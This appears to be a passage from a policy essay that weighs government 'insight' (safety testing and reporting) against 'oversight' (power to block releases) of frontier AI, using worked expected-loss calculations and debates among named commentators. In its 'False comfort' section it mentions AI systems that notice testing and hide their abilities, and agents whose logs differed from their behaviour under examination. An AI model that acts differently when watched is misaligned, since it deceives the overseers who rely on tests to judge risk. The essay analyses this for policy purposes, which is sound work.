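Without a test, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100, or 10. That is less than the cost of the precaution, so nobody takes it. With a perfect test and the power to act on it, the government requires the precaution only for dangerous models. The expected loss falls from 10 to 0.1 × 20, or 2, so insight is worth 8.

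If the government cannot order the precaution, the developer decides whether to take it. The developer would pay the full 20 but suffer only part of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. If it bears 15% of the harm, a disaster costs it 15, so it saves money by ignoring the test. The expected loss returns to 10 and insight is worth nothing. If it bears 25%, a disaster costs it 25, so it takes the precaution without an order and insight is again worth 8. The developer has a financial reason to act on the test only if it bears more than 20% of the harm.

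The government might also get its power later. Let q be the probability that the harm arrives first, and suppose that until then the developer ignores the results. Insight is then worth:

8 × (1 − q)

If q is 0.25, insight is worth 6. If q is 0.75, it is worth only 2.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones, and the government can act immediately. The expected loss has three parts:

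- Dangerous models that the test catches: 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6
- Dangerous models that it misses: 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2
- Safe models that it flags: 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8

The total is 5.4, so insight is worth 4.6.

| Test | Power to act | Expected loss | Value of insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes no difference | 10 | None |
| Perfect | Immediate | 2 | 8 |
| Perfect | None, and the developer bears under 20% of the harm | 10 | 0 |
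| Perfect | None, and the developer bears over 20% of the harm | 2 | 8 |
| Perfect | Later, with a 25% chance that the harm comes first | 4 | 6 |
| 80% detection, 10% false alarms | Immediate | 5.4 | 4.6 |

Test errors also make developers less likely to act on their own. Only 47% of the models that trigger an alarm are dangerous (0.08 ÷ 0.17), so the expected harm after an alarm is 47 instead of 100. A developer would have to bear about 42.5% of the harm for the precaution to be worth 20 to it. Poor tests therefore strengthen the case for giving someone else the decision, even though they make that person's decisions worse.

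Winter and Bullock disagree with Christiano largely about whether the worst dangers will arrive before a regulator can be built. Someone who expects those dangers in ten years has time to spend three years building one, but someone who expects them within three years does not. People who favour insight alone usually think that developers have enough to lose to act carefully when others can see what they are doing, or that others can use the information to protect themselves.

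### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation undervalues insight alone because it allows only one response to a bad result. A government without power over the developer can still warn the public. If a warning lets hospitals and banks prepare at a cost of 5, and this cuts the harm from 100 to 60, the net saving is 35 for each dangerous model. Averaged over all models, insight is then worth 3.5 even if the developer ignores the test.

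Liability could also change the developer's decision. Ball told Wiblin that suing for damages is useful when direct regulation would be premature, because courts can respond to harms that nobody predicted. A report showing that a company knew about a danger would make it easier to sue, and so increase the share of the harm that the company bears. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so a company worth 15 could never bear 20% of a harm of 100.

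Information about one model can improve the law for later models. The calculation does not count this benefit, although it was Amodei's main reason for supporting transparency.

However, the calculation assumes that officials use their power honestly. If abuse of that power does society an average harm of 8, even a perfect test brings no gain. With the imperfect test, an average harm of 4.6 is enough to cancel the gain. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously and suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That would make some abuses harder, but it would not stop an official from delaying a political opponent's product.

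The harm from each wrong refusal may also be far greater than 20. A safe model that officials keep off the market might have found a treatment or helped defend a power grid. Winter and Bullock compare this with nuclear power, where they blame excessive regulation for air pollution that killed hundreds of thousands of people. In the example with the imperfect test, insight combined with power would do more harm than good if the harm from each wrong refusal were greater than about 71.

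### False comfort

Critics worry that people will relax because a government is watching. Christiano has raised the concern that AI systems can notice they are being tested and change their behaviour. Barnett adds that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities, so it is hard to infer the level of risk from a score.

In the calculation, if models learn to hide their abilities and detection falls from 80% to 40%, the value of the test falls from 4.6 to 1.4. If detection falls below 22.5%, acting on the alarms does more harm than good, and the government would do better to ignore the test. Overconfidence also reduces the test's value. If companies and hospitals respond to a good result by dropping other precautions, a dangerous model that passes will do more harm than it would have done without a test. With detection at 80%, that harm would have to rise from 100 to 330 before the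 test was useless.

So a test that creates some false comfort is worth running only if it is fairly good. An agency can limit false comfort by looking at more than test scores. A model that behaves well for an examiner may leave a different record in the company's logs, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The agency can also publish what it did not test and avoid announcing that a model is "safe".

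The objection about false comfort applies at least as strongly to oversight. People are more likely to trust a product with a government licence than one with a published score, and officials who granted the licence have a reason to defend it. Silicon Valley Bank's customers might reasonably have assumed that examiners with so much power would not let the bank fail. The risk of false comfort is a good reason to improve the tests, but not a reason to prefer oversight to insight.

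### Whether insight leads to control

Some opponents of regulation fear that a government that starts by watching AI development will go on to intervene in it. As Winter and Bullock describe the worry, a regulator with new powers may imagine problems that call for them. They reply that reporting duties and expert staff give a regulator little power to intervene, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies that have them.

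The events of 2026 seem to support the fear. Ten days after Trump invited developers to a voluntary review, his administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Four days later, in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball compared the order to a country with no drug regulator inviting companies to show it their medicines, then banning one indefinitely because a few patients fall ill. He thought every frontier developer now needed the government's approval in practice, whatever the official policy.

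But the review can't have caused the order because, as Hyperdimensional notes, the review had not started yet. Officials would have had Amazon's report and the power to control exports even if Trump had never proposed a review. The dispute is better evidence of what happens when a government has a strong power and no agreed process for using it. Ball drew a similar lesson. He wanted Congress to pass a law that restrained the government as well as the industry, and pointed out that the real drug regulator has to explain a refusal in writing and allow appeals.

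California is a better example of insight leading to stronger rules. The governor ordered new safety rules in the reporting law's first year, after the law had failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Officials who gather evidence to decide whether they need more power will sometimes decide that they do, though opponents may call this a slippery slope.

In other cases the process has stopped or gone backwards. Biden's reporting duty was repealed, and the National Transportation Safety Board has investigated accidents for more than half a century without gaining the power to ground an aircraft. Insight makes control more likely, though not inevitable, when it reveals a danger, and perhaps when officials fear blame for a danger they knew about. Legislators who want to limit control can do so in the law, for example by barring an agency from using confidential reports to block a release.

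### Whether companies favour insight to delay regulation

Critics of the industry fear the opposite, that insight will substitute for control. A developer that reports to the government can say that it is already regulated while keeping control of its releases. Winter and Bullock note that no AI company objected in principle to the Commerce Department's reporting rule, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. Companies may have accepted the duty because it was sensible, because it would not have changed what they did, or both. Barnett expects companies to lobby harder against restraint as they grow richer, and thinks their leaders tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI.

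OpenAI's proposals give the critics some support. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that decisions about frontier risks should be made by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone", but the plan leaves the final decision on release with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint as a sequence of steps whose prerequisites are not stated. A duty that takes effect only once the government has built up its capacity may never take effect, without any company having to oppose it.

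Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025, and in 2026 it asked for the government to have the power to block models, so for at least one company, insight came before a request for stronger rules. Amodei says Anthropic never thought transparency was enough, only that nothing more seemed possible at the time. Ball also came to want more than published documents, though he hoped competing private bodies under government supervision would provide much of the oversight. He now works for OpenAI, which has an interest in the outcome.

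Demanding oversight first can cause delay too. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, California had no reporting law for frontier models until 2026. If supporters in 2024 had asked only for reporting, officials might have received their first reports a year earlier.

The text of a proposal is easier to judge than a company's motives. Ball's 2024 essay would have allowed stronger rules once somebody had demonstrated the need for them, but it did not specify who would decide or what would count as a demonstration. A company that wanted to put off regulation forever could accept that wording. It would have more trouble accepting a law that began with reporting and, after 18 months, gave the government the power to block releases unless Congress voted to cancel that power. A company that sincerely wanted the government to learn first would have less reason to object, because officials would have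 18 months of reports before they could block anything.
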